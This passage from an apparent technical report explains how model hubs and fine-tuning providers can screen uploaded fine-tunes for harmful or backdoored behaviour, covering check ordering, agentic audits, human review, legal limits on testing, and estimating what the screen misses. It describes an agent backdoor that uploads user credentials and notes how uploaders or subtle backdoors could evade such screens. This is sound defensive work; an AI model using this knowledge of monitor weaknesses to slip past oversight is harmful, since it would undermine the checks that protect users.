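At invented prices of $0.05 for an automatic score, $5 for an audit and $100 for a human review, running the checks in sequence costs about $0.46 per fine-tune, or $4,600 for the batch. Auditing every fine-tune and reviewing the 111 alerts would cost about $61,100.

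The order of two automatic checks has no effect on which fine-tunes fail both, but it does affect the cost. Check A should run before check B if

c_A / (1 − q_A) < c_B / (1 − q_B)

where q is the share of fine-tunes that a check flags. Each side is the cost of clearing one fine-tune, so the rule puts the cheapest way of clearing fine-tunes first. Here it costs about five cents with the score and about five dollars with the audit.

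### When the errors are correlated

The 67% precision depends on the audit wrongly flagging only 1% of the benign fine-tunes it receives. The score selected these 499 models for their suspicious weights, so they are not a random sample. If the audit wrongly flags 10% of them, about 50 benign models reach reviewers along with the 10 harmful ones. Precision falls to about 17%, and reviewers get 60 cases instead of 15.

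The audit can have a 10% false-alarm rate among the benign fine-tunes that the score flags and still have a 1% rate overall. Auditing all 9,980 benign fine-tunes would raise about 100 false alarms, and half of those could easily fall among the 499 that the score had flagged. A tester who tried the audit on randomly chosen benign models would measure the 1% rate and see no sign of the problem. In the worst case, all 100 false alarms would fall among the 499, and the score would reduce the number of audits without removing any false alarms.

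There are good reasons to expect some correlation. A long training run on harmless data can move the weights far and weaken the model's refusals, so it can raise both the weight score and the number of harmful answers. A harmless fine-tune can also resemble a harmful one in its weights and data. Egler and colleagues point out that someone could use their benign model trained on educational insecure code as a source of exploits, so an auditor has a reason to give it a high score.

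Sharing evidence between the tiers makes this worse. An agent that sees a high risk score may read ambiguous answers as harmful, so it is safer to give the agent test prompts drawn from the model diff but withhold the score.

Repeating the same check helps less than multiplying its error rates would suggest. Egler and colleagues' agent mistook protein data for false medical information because of the content of the data, so another run could easily make the same mistake. They recognised that combining several audits might "amplify poor reasoning", although it improved detection in their test.

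Checks that use different evidence should have less correlated errors. Checks based on weight directions and checks based on activations make partly different mistakes, so a hub could put an activation check between the weight score and the audit. Africa and colleagues also suggest combining weight screening with reviewing the model's description and matching images against databases of known abuse material.

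A screener can measure the correlation directly by auditing benign fine-tunes that the score has flagged. With a 5% false positive rate, the score would flag about 250 of the 5,000 benign fine-tunes in a calibration set. The audit would wrongly flag two or three of those 250 if its false positive rate on them were 1%, and about 25 if it were 10%, so the results would almost always distinguish the two rates. At $5 each, the 250 audits would cost $1,250.

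Recall can be higher or lower depending on how often the score and the audit miss the same harmful fine-tunes. Suppose the audit alone would catch 11.2 of the 20 on average. The sequence could catch all of those if the audit would also have missed every model the score missed. If the score missed two that the audit would have caught, the sequence would find about nine. The range is narrow only because the score misses so few. With a score that had 60% recall, the same audit could find anywhere from three to 11.

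### Why the score should favour recall

A harmful fine-tune that the score clears never reaches the audit or any later check, whereas flagging a benign one usually only adds one audit. The table compares three invented operating points for the score, using the prices above and assuming independent errors. The last column gives the added cost per additional harmful model found, compared with the row above.

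| Score's recall and false positive rate | Audits | Harmful models found | False alarms after the audit | Cost of each extra find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 0.5% | 62 | 6.7 | 0.5 | |
| 90%, 5% | 517 | 10.1 | 5 | $910 |
| 97%, 20% | 2,015 | 10.9 | 20 | $11,500 |
| No score, audit everything | 10,000 | 11.2 | 100 | $141,000 |

If a miss costs $50,000, the invented figure used earlier, the third row is the best choice. Its threshold flags a fifth of all benign fine-tunes, which would be far too many if the score led straight to blocking. If the checks' errors were correlated, this loose threshold would be less attractive because more of the extra alerts would reach human reviewers.

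Cheaper audits also favour a looser threshold. If an audit cost $1, moving from the third row to auditing every model would cost about $46,000 per extra harmful model found. That is slightly less than the cost of missing one, so the score would hardly be worth using.

In the 90% row, the score misses two harmful models and the audit misses eight. Improving the score further could catch at most about one more harmful model on average, so improving the audit should come first.

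### A cascade that researchers have measured

Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor for AI agents that run shell commands on a user's computer. It screens individual actions rather than models, but its structure is the same. A small classifier with 66 million parameters labels each command safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A larger language model then reads the conversation around a flagged command and decides whether the user's request justified it.

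The monitor's test set contained 10,007 commands, including some from a backdoor that uploads the user's credentials. "Detection" is the share of malicious commands flagged, and the delay is an average over all commands.

| Set-up | Detection | False positive rate | Commands sent to the judge | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | none | 4 ms |
| Critical commands go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
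| Critical and warning commands go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| Critical commands go to GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Critical commands go to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

The 2-billion-parameter judge removed nearly 90% of the classifier's false alarms without clearing any malicious commands the classifier had caught. The smallest judge removed even more false alarms but cleared two such commands. A second tier cannot raise recall, and a weak one can lower it even when its false positive rate looks excellent.

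The published rates also allow a rough check for correlated errors between the classifier and the judge. They imply that the 2-billion-parameter judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the benign commands the classifier marked critical and about 9% of those it marked warning. The judge's false-alarm rate therefore depended little on the classifier's severity rating, perhaps because only the judge was given the conversation.

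Sending the warnings to the judge only added false alarms, because the classifier had already marked every malicious command as critical. But every malicious command in the test was the same upload in a different conversation, so 100% detection means that the monitor caught one attack consistently. Because a different attack might have been marked as a warning, this result doesn't mean a screener should ignore its middling scores.

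Most alerts were correct because about a third of the test commands were malicious. If only 0.2% of commands were malicious, as in the running example, about 10% of alerts would be correct at a false positive rate of 1.73%.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who gets only a model's name and a risk score has to repeat the investigation. Egler and colleagues required their agent to end each audit with its key findings, a summary of concrete evidence and a risk level, which is a good start for a case file. A fuller file would contain:

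- the exact base model, the uploader or customer, and any known copies or conversions
- the risk score and how it compares with the scores of benign fine-tunes in the same group
- the prompts that produced harmful answers, the answers themselves, and the base model's answers to the same prompts
- how many prompts the audit tried, how many failed, and the settings needed to repeat the test
- evidence that the model is harmless, including any innocent explanation for the change
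- the policy rule at issue and the model's likely reach

When the screener has the training examples, reading them can settle some cases quickly. For example, anyone who looked at the protein data would probably see that it was not medical advice.

Reviewers should handle copies of a model together. If a hub has already judged an uncensored model, reviewers should confirm that its compressed versions are copies and then apply the same decision to them.

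### Workload and queues

If each case takes two hours to review, the 15 cases from the independent example take 30 hours, and the 60 from the correlated one take 120. Without the audit, reviewers would face 517 cases and more than 1,000 hours of work. If the 10,000 fine-tunes arrive over seven weeks, the 60 cases take about 17 hours a week. A hub receiving 5,000 adapters a day would generate 60 cases every two days, enough to occupy about ten people each reviewing for six hours a day.

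A team with barely enough reviewers will still have long delays, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. Suppose cases arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in order, and review times vary widely around an average of s (technically, they follow an exponential distribution). If the work takes up a share ρ of the reviewer's available time, then

average wait before a review starts = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

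| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait for two-hour cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 working hours |
| 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 95% | 38 |
| 99% | 198 |

A reviewer with 20 hours a week for the 60 cases is busy 86% of that time, and a case waits 12 working hours on average, more than half the reviewer's week. If harmful uploads rose 3.8-fold, as new uncensored models did after Heretic's release, the reviewer would have 88 cases and 25 hours of work a week. The backlog would grow by about five hours every week until the screener added staff or raised a threshold. Real waits are probably longer than the formula predicts, because uploads surge when a popular base model comes out.

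A screener must also decide whether to release a flagged fine-tune while it waits for review. Holding it back prevents harm in the meantime, but if precision is 17%, 83% of flagged models are false alarms, so most of the makers delayed are honest. A hub could hold only the models that could do the most harm, and reviewers should take cases in order of expected harm, not arrival.

### Why reviewers miss rare targets

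Human review is one more tier, so its recall multiplies with that of the earlier tiers. If ten of the original 20 harmful models reach reviewers, the whole sequence finds about nine of the 20 when reviewers catch 93% of those ten, and seven when they catch 70%.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known visual search experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and experience doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

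The precision of the automatic checks is the share of harmful models among those that reach human reviewers. That share would be 0.2% if reviewers saw every upload, 3.5% if they saw only the models the score flagged, and 17% to 67% if they saw only what remained after the audit. Filtering out benign fine-tunes therefore saves reviewers time and may also help them notice the harmful ones.

A particular kind of harm can still be very rare among the cases reviewers see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees uncensored models every week could overlook a backdoor that turns up once a year.

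Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how often reviewers miss harmful models. Suppose a model has a 17% chance of being harmful, and use the earlier invented costs of $50,000 for a miss and $2,000 for a wrongful block. If the reviewer misses 7% of harmful models and never blocks a harmless one, a $100 review has an expected cost of about $700, compared with $1,700 for blocking immediately. If the reviewer misses 30%, the expected cost of review rises to about $2,600, so blocking immediately would be cheaper.

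Simple remedies for people missing rare targets in visual searches have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped, a burst of trials with common targets and feedback on whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms.

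Becker and colleagues spread such trials through the task instead. They asked 102 students to look for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target to 250 ordinary ones raised the detection rate in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

A screener could mix known harmful models into the review queue in the same way. At the same ratio, 60 real cases would need 12 planted ones, which would add 24 hours of work. The planted cases would have to cover every kind of harm, because when students looked for two targets, the benefit depended on how often each had appeared in the added trials. The evidence on planting is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people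 screen each case.

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers miss different things. If each independently misses 30% of harmful models and either can flag a model, together they miss only 9%. But *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, while they tend to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly. Two reviewers with the same file could therefore both overlook a subtle backdoor. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as fresh test prompts, would probably help more than a second reading of the same file.

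All of this evidence comes from people searching images, usually for a few seconds at a time, so the percentages may not carry over to a two-hour review. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. If that is right, short shifts and varied work may also help people who read case files.

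### The possible decisions

A reviewer who can only approve or block will often have to choose badly. Five decisions cover most cases:

| Decision | When it fits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The evidence has an innocent explanation | The audit may have missed the harmful behaviour |
| Release with monitoring | Some suspicion remains, but the likely harm is limited | A hub can't watch people use a downloaded model |
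| Ask the uploader | A missing fact, such as the training data or the purpose, could settle the case | The answer may be false, and honest people may not reply |
| Restrict | The model is acceptable for some users or uses | Copies can escape the restriction |
| Block | The evidence shows a serious breach of policy | A mistake hurts an honest maker, and the uploader may try again elsewhere |

Monitoring suits providers because they see every prompt and can withdraw the model. A user who gets a model from a hub and runs it as an agent could install a command monitor like the one Pallakonda and colleagues built.

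The screener should ask the uploader for something it can check, such as the training file, which would let it look for the suspected behaviour and perhaps repeat the training. Asking whether the model is safe is nearly useless. A fine-tuning provider already has the training file and may only need to ask what the customer wants the model to do.

A provider can limit a model to the customer's own staff, and a hub can require approval before anyone downloads a model. These restrictions suit legitimate but risky work, such as a model that writes exploits for security researchers. They are a poor compromise when the reviewer can't decide, because the approved users may be the people who wanted the harmful behaviour.

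Every decision a reviewer makes needs to be based on a written policy. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could drift into censorship without clear policies and human oversight.

### When testing would be illegal

Screeners can't use this sequence for models suspected of producing child sexual abuse material, because a behavioural audit would mean trying to generate it, which is illegal in the United States and some other jurisdictions. They have to refer such a model based on its internal score, without seeing any output.

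Possession of the model may also be illegal. The British government told the House of Lords that the law already covered AI-generated abuse images but not the fine-tuned models that help to create them (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill made it an offence to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply such an image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. It received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Section 72 contains the offence for England and Wales. In July, the official online text still labelled it "Prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force (*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72*, 2026).

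Once the offence applies, a hub that knowingly keeps a flagged adapter for further tests could be taking a legal risk. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* lists defences for the regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies. Ministers can also permit other organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* names AI developers and child protection organisations as candidates. A hub without such permission should refer the alert to an authorised body. It should agree beforehand with that body and its own lawyers who may hold the file and whether to preserve or delete it.

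The authorised body will get many false alarms if the hub sends it everything that one score flags. In the running example, a weight score with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would produce 517 referrals, 18 of them justified. Before referring these models, the hub could run the noise-based activation check of Suriyakumar and colleagues on them, which produces no images. For FLUX.1-dev, this check had 100% recall and a 4.21% false positive rate on safe adapters. If those rates held here and the two checks' errors were independent, about 39 referrals would remain, and 46% of them would be justified.

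The two checks are probably not independent, because harmless adapters that draw children for picture books might trigger both. Some apparent false alarms may also be harmful adapters, and Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend further inspecting the adult adapters that their classifier labelled as illegal.

The law limits how far researchers can improve such checks. One earlier method for auditing image generators without producing images needs sample images of the target concept, so it cannot be used for abuse material. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to tune their noise inputs to separate the classes better, because the tuned inputs might lead a model to generate illegal images, and a court might treat the tuning as intent to do so.

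## Finding out what the screen misses

A screener can calculate precision from its records, because someone checks the alerts. Recall also depends on the harmful fine-tunes that scored below the threshold, which nobody checks. In the running example, the illustrative weight score flags 517 fine-tunes, 18 of them harmful. If later checks confirm all 18, the records will contain no harmful fine-tunes that the score missed, so its recall will appear to be 100%. The records would look the same whether the other 9,483 fine-tunes included 2 harmful ones or 200.

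### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a cancer scan for 500 people. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people; 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among everyone who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the 40 people represent all 400 with normal scans, so their five cancers imply about 50 in that group. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers, so recall is only 57%.

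The PSA blood test for prostate cancer is a real example of verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the PSA level is high, but one US trial recommended it to every man who had not been diagnosed with prostate cancer after seven years. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used that trial to estimate a recall of 20.5% at a cutoff of 4.1 in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*. A Finnish trial counted only the cancers that screening found or that came to light before the next screening. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* reports an uncorrected recall of 86.3% for that trial at a cutoff of 4. Verification bias may not explain the whole gap, because the US men all started with low PSA levels and biopsies also find slow-growing cancers that might never cause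 symptoms.

A screener can also bias its results by checking flagged fine-tunes more carefully than unflagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes recall look too high. A hub would make this mistake if it gave each flagged fine-tune a two-hour review and each unflagged one only a quick set of prompts.

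### Random audits

The most direct way to find out what the screen misses is to audit a random sample of the unflagged fine-tunes. If 300 audits find nothing harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged fine-tunes could still be harmful by the 3/n bound, or about 95 misses. Recall could then be as low as 18/113, or 16%. The table also includes results for an audit that catches only 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes, like Egler and colleagues' agent.

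| Audits, none finding harm | Possible misses, perfect audit | Lowest recall | Possible misses, 56.2% audit | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 16% | 169 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 39% | 51 | 26% |
| 1,400 | 20 | 47% | 36 | 33% |

At the earlier invented price of $5 each, 1,400 audits cost $7,000, more than the $4,600 for running the whole sequence of checks on the batch. The audits would also only put an upper bound of 20 on the number of misses, when the true number is two.

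Finding no harmful models in a sample of 300 is weak evidence that the screen works, because this would often happen even with a poor screen. If the screen missed two harmful models among the 9,483, a perfect audit of 300 would find neither about 94% of the time. If it missed 20, the audit would still find none 53% of the time. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same problem in document searches, where a small sample of the unretrieved documents can give a false impression of perfect recall.

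If the sample includes one harmful fine-tune, it counts as about 32 misses, and the estimated recall drops from 100% to 36%. Cronin and Vickers found similar jumps in published medical studies. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single additional miss would have lowered to 70%. Resampling the data doesn't give a useful margin of error when the sample contains no misses, because every resample will also contain none.

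A screener can spread the audits over several batches and pool the results. Auditing 300 unflagged fine-tunes from each of five batches gives 1,500 audits. If none of those models is found to be harmful, that is enough to put an upper limit of about 19 on the average number of misses per batch. This takes eight months for a screener that gets one batch every seven weeks, but a hub receiving 5,000 adapters a day could do it in ten days. Pooling works only if the screen and the mix of uploads stay the same throughout.

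### Auditing more heavily near the threshold

If missed models tend to score just below the threshold, the screener can concentrate its audits there and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards by counting each harmful fine-tune it finds as 1/s, where s is the share of models it audited in that fine-tune's score band.

Suppose it audits 200 of the 1,000 fine-tunes closest to the threshold (the upper band) and 100 of the other 8,483 (the lower band). Each harmful fine-tune found in the upper band then counts as five in the estimate of total misses, and each one found in the lower band counts as about 85. If both misses are in the upper band and an audit always recognizes a harmful fine-tune, the chance of finding at least one is 36%, compared with 6% if the 300 audits were spread evenly. If both are in the lower band, the chance is 2%.

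The weighted estimate is right on average wherever the misses are, but its precision depends on guessing well which band they are in. The ideal sampling rate for a band is roughly proportional to the square root of the share of its fine-tunes that are harmful. The plan above samples the upper band 17 times as densely as the lower one, which is ideal only if harm is nearly 300 times as common in the upper band. Sampling the lower band so thinly also weakens the worst-case guarantee, because 100 clean audits there are still consistent with about 250 misses.

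Some evidence suggests that errors cluster near thresholds. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security holes in 31,132 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. It didn't count skills with middling scores as vulnerable, but a manual review of 50 of them found that 22 were. About 26% of the skills in that collection were vulnerable, and the pattern could be different for harmful fine-tunes, which are rare. A backdoor built to look ordinary might get one of the lowest scores.

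The weights also magnify labelling mistakes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which evaluated a model for finding pregnancies in police crash reports, planned to check 100 reports in one score band instead of 15. With only 15, one mislabelled report would have counted as more than 300 reports.

Ideally the screener would audit only the fine-tunes that the screen got wrong, but that would require knowing beforehand which ones they are, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) presents a method that adjusts the sampling as labels come in. This could help a large hub, but a batch with two misses would provide very little data for adjusting the sampling.

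### Planting known harmful fine-tunes

A screener can also make harmful fine-tunes itself and submit them alongside the real uploads. If it plants 50 and the screen flags 45, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. This interval's width doesn't depend on how rare harmful uploads are. Sending the planted models through every tier also measures the recall of the whole sequence, including the human reviewers.

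The estimate is accurate for real uploads only if the planted models are equally hard to catch. They may be easier, because the screener builds them with methods it already knows, often the same ones it used to train its classifier. Test models also tend to leave unusually clear traces. Researchers typically train them on a narrow set of examples, and the topic then affects their activations even on unrelated text. For one model trained on false facts about baking, the average activation difference on random web pages decoded to words like "Cake" and "Culinary". More varied training data makes these traces fainter, so a screen could catch nearly every planted model and still miss harmful models trained on a broader mix.

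The training method matters too. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) scored test models by how little of the planted behaviour was readable in their activations, with 100% meaning no trace. Models that had learned about cake baking from synthetic documents scored about 75% to 78%. Their own models, which had planted biases about patients' gender, age or race, scored at least 98.9% when trained without added chat data. A screen that relies on these traces would do very well on the baking models but might fail on the medical ones.

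Planted models can also make a screen look worse than it is. Crude training sometimes damages a model's general abilities, which can make the planted behaviour harder for some tools to detect. Wang and colleagues tested a tool that turns activations into words on 19 models and found that it worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A screener should therefore plant models made in several ways and report recall separately for each. For child abuse imagery, the screener can plant only legal stand-ins.

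### Comparing detectors and tracing incidents

Another approach is to run a second detector that uses different evidence. Suppose it finds ten harmful fine-tunes in the batch, and the weight score had flagged nine of them. The weight score's estimated recall is then 9/10, and the estimated total number of harmful fine-tunes is 18 × 10/9, or 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

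The method assumes that the two detectors miss fine-tunes independently. If both detectors catch the 15 crude fine-tunes among the 20 harmful ones and miss the five subtle ones, their catches overlap completely, and the estimated recall is 100% even though the true recall is 75%.

Detectors at a compressor factory were far from independent, at least in their false alarms. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two detectors flagged the same 480 compressors, but only 21% of those with a clear verdict on review were faulty, compared with 40% for a third detector on its own. The first two were both reacting to knocks and corrupted recordings.

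A screener with several detectors can use Chao's estimator to estimate how many harmful fine-tunes they all missed. The estimate is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of harmful fine-tunes that exactly one detector found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If f₁ is 6 and f₂ is 4, about 4.5 remain unfound. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses this kind of estimate to decide when people can stop searching a document collection. The estimate tends to be too low when some cases are harder to find than others, and it can't account for harmful models that no detector could find.

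A screener can study real misses by looking up the scores of models that users or police later report. This requires keeping every fine-tune's score and the version of the detector that produced it. In the Finnish trial, the same check showed that 40 of the 129 cancers that appeared between screenings were in men whose PSA had been below 3.

Recall estimated from incidents is usually too high, because many missed models never lead to a report. Popular models are also more likely to be reported, so the estimate is closer to recall weighted by how widely each model is used. The reported models' original screening scores can still suggest whether a slightly lower threshold would have caught them or whether the scores gave no sign of harm.

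### Correcting for an imperfect audit

A random audit can also estimate prevalence, but the audit's own errors bias the result. With R and F as the audit's own recall and false positive rate, the earlier formula for alert volume gives the share of fine-tunes it flags:

observed rate = πR + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (observed rate − F) / (R − F)

Suppose the screener runs an audit with R = 56.2% and F = 1% on 1,000 random fine-tunes from the full batch. On average it flags about 11, of which ten are benign. The observed rate of 1.1% is more than five times the true prevalence of 0.2%. The correction recovers 0.2% if the audit flags exactly the average number, but that rarely happens:

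| Fine-tunes flagged out of 1,000 | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% |
| 11 | 0.2% |
| 14 | 0.7% |

All three counts are well within ordinary chance variation. When prevalence is below F, most of the observed positives are false alarms, and the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Auditing all 10,000 fine-tunes would reduce the random error to about 0.2 percentage points, which is still as large as the prevalence.

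More audits also don't correct an error in the false positive rate, F. If F were actually 0.5% instead of 1%, 11 flagged fine-tunes would imply a prevalence of 1.1%. The agent's 1% estimate is based on a single false alarm, so it could easily be wrong by that much.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) warns that the correction often gives negative prevalences and that its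 usual form treats the error rates as exactly known.

The same formula applies when an AI model judges the answers in an audit, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for that purpose. But a judge's error rates can change with the model it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one AI judge to mark answers to biology questions. The judge's R − F was 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model. A screener that measured the judge's error rates on one base model and applied them to another could get a badly wrong prevalence estimate.

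When harm is rare, it is better to have people review everything the audit flags. If they catch all the false alarms, F falls to zero and the prevalence is the confirmed rate divided by R. Reviewing the 11 flagged fine-tunes would cost about $1,100 at the invented price of $100 each used earlier. The estimate would still be imprecise, because reviewers would confirm only about one harmful fine-tune on average.

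### When the labels are wrong

All these methods depend on reviewers judging each fine-tune correctly, and reviewers make mistakes. In a random audit of 300 unflagged fine-tunes, wrongly labelling one benign model as harmful adds 32 to the estimated number of misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

Feng and colleagues measured this problem at the factory. In a sample of compressors that the detectors had passed, their reviewer judged 13.3% to be faulty. They then gave the same reviewer a blind test that included units with planted faults. The reviewer caught 19 of 21 faulty units but also called 11 of 19 sound ones faulty, not counting recordings the reviewer couldn't decide on. The test used the hardest recordings, so the team assumed a lower false positive rate of 5% to 10% for ordinary ones. Correcting for that rate reduced the estimated share of faulty units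 among those passed to between 4% and 10%.

Some apparent false alarms are correct detections. This may be true of some adult-content adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues' classifier labelled as illegal. Suppose a screen flags 20 of 1,000 adult adapters that were labelled as legal. If all 1,000 are legal, the false positive rate is 2%. If five of the flagged adapters are illegal, the rate is about 1.5%, and five of the apparent errors are harmful models that the screen correctly caught. Retraining the classifier on the original labels would teach it to clear similar models.

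Labels on hubs are unreliable because uploaders choose them. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that many adapters labelled safe specialise in adult content. To compare safe and adult adapters, they combined the hub's records with user reports and the results of a classifier applied to the sample images.

Only an authorised body can settle a suspected case of illegal imagery. Until it does, the hub should mark the case as unresolved and calculate its error rates twice, counting unresolved cases first as harmful and then as benign. Some cases may never have an agreed answer. In the review of 50 agent skills with middling scores, experts disagreed about nine.

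### When to recalibrate

Screeners should recalibrate for every new base model, and the layers that are useful for screening may also change. Suriyakumar and colleagues had to combine several layers to get good results, and they chose different ones for each image generator. Until a screener has tested its score on a new base model, it should send that model's fine-tunes straight to the next check.

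A new training method is another trigger, since Wang and colleagues found that the training method affects how easily internal tools can read a planted behaviour. The screener should use the new method to make both harmful fine-tunes to plant and benign ones to add to its calibration set.

The number of alerts is the easiest warning sign to monitor. In the running example, the weight score should flag about 517 fine-tunes per batch, and with random variation alone the count would usually fall between about 470 and 560. A count outside that range suggests that the uploads or the detector have changed. The factory tracks the share of compressors in its highest risk group, which should stay below 1% but ranged from 0.24% to 1.85% across nine test campaigns.

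Uploaders may be adapting to the screen even if the alert count stays steady. If all 18 harmful fine-tunes that the score now catches began to evade it, the count would fall only from 517 to 499. Better warning signs are a reported model with a very low original score, an unusual number of misses in the random audits, or a drop in recall on newly made planted models.

Suriyakumar and colleagues expect screens that rely on uploaders' training habits to degrade quickly, because uploaders can change those habits without changing what a model does. They ask researchers who find a weakness in their method to report it privately and publish only after everyone using the method has a fix. A hub can also make uploaders adapt more slowly by not telling them their scores.

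After recalibrating, the screener has to restart its pooled audit count because the earlier audits tested a different screen. It should also rescore the models it already hosts, which takes little computation if it stored the features from each model diff.
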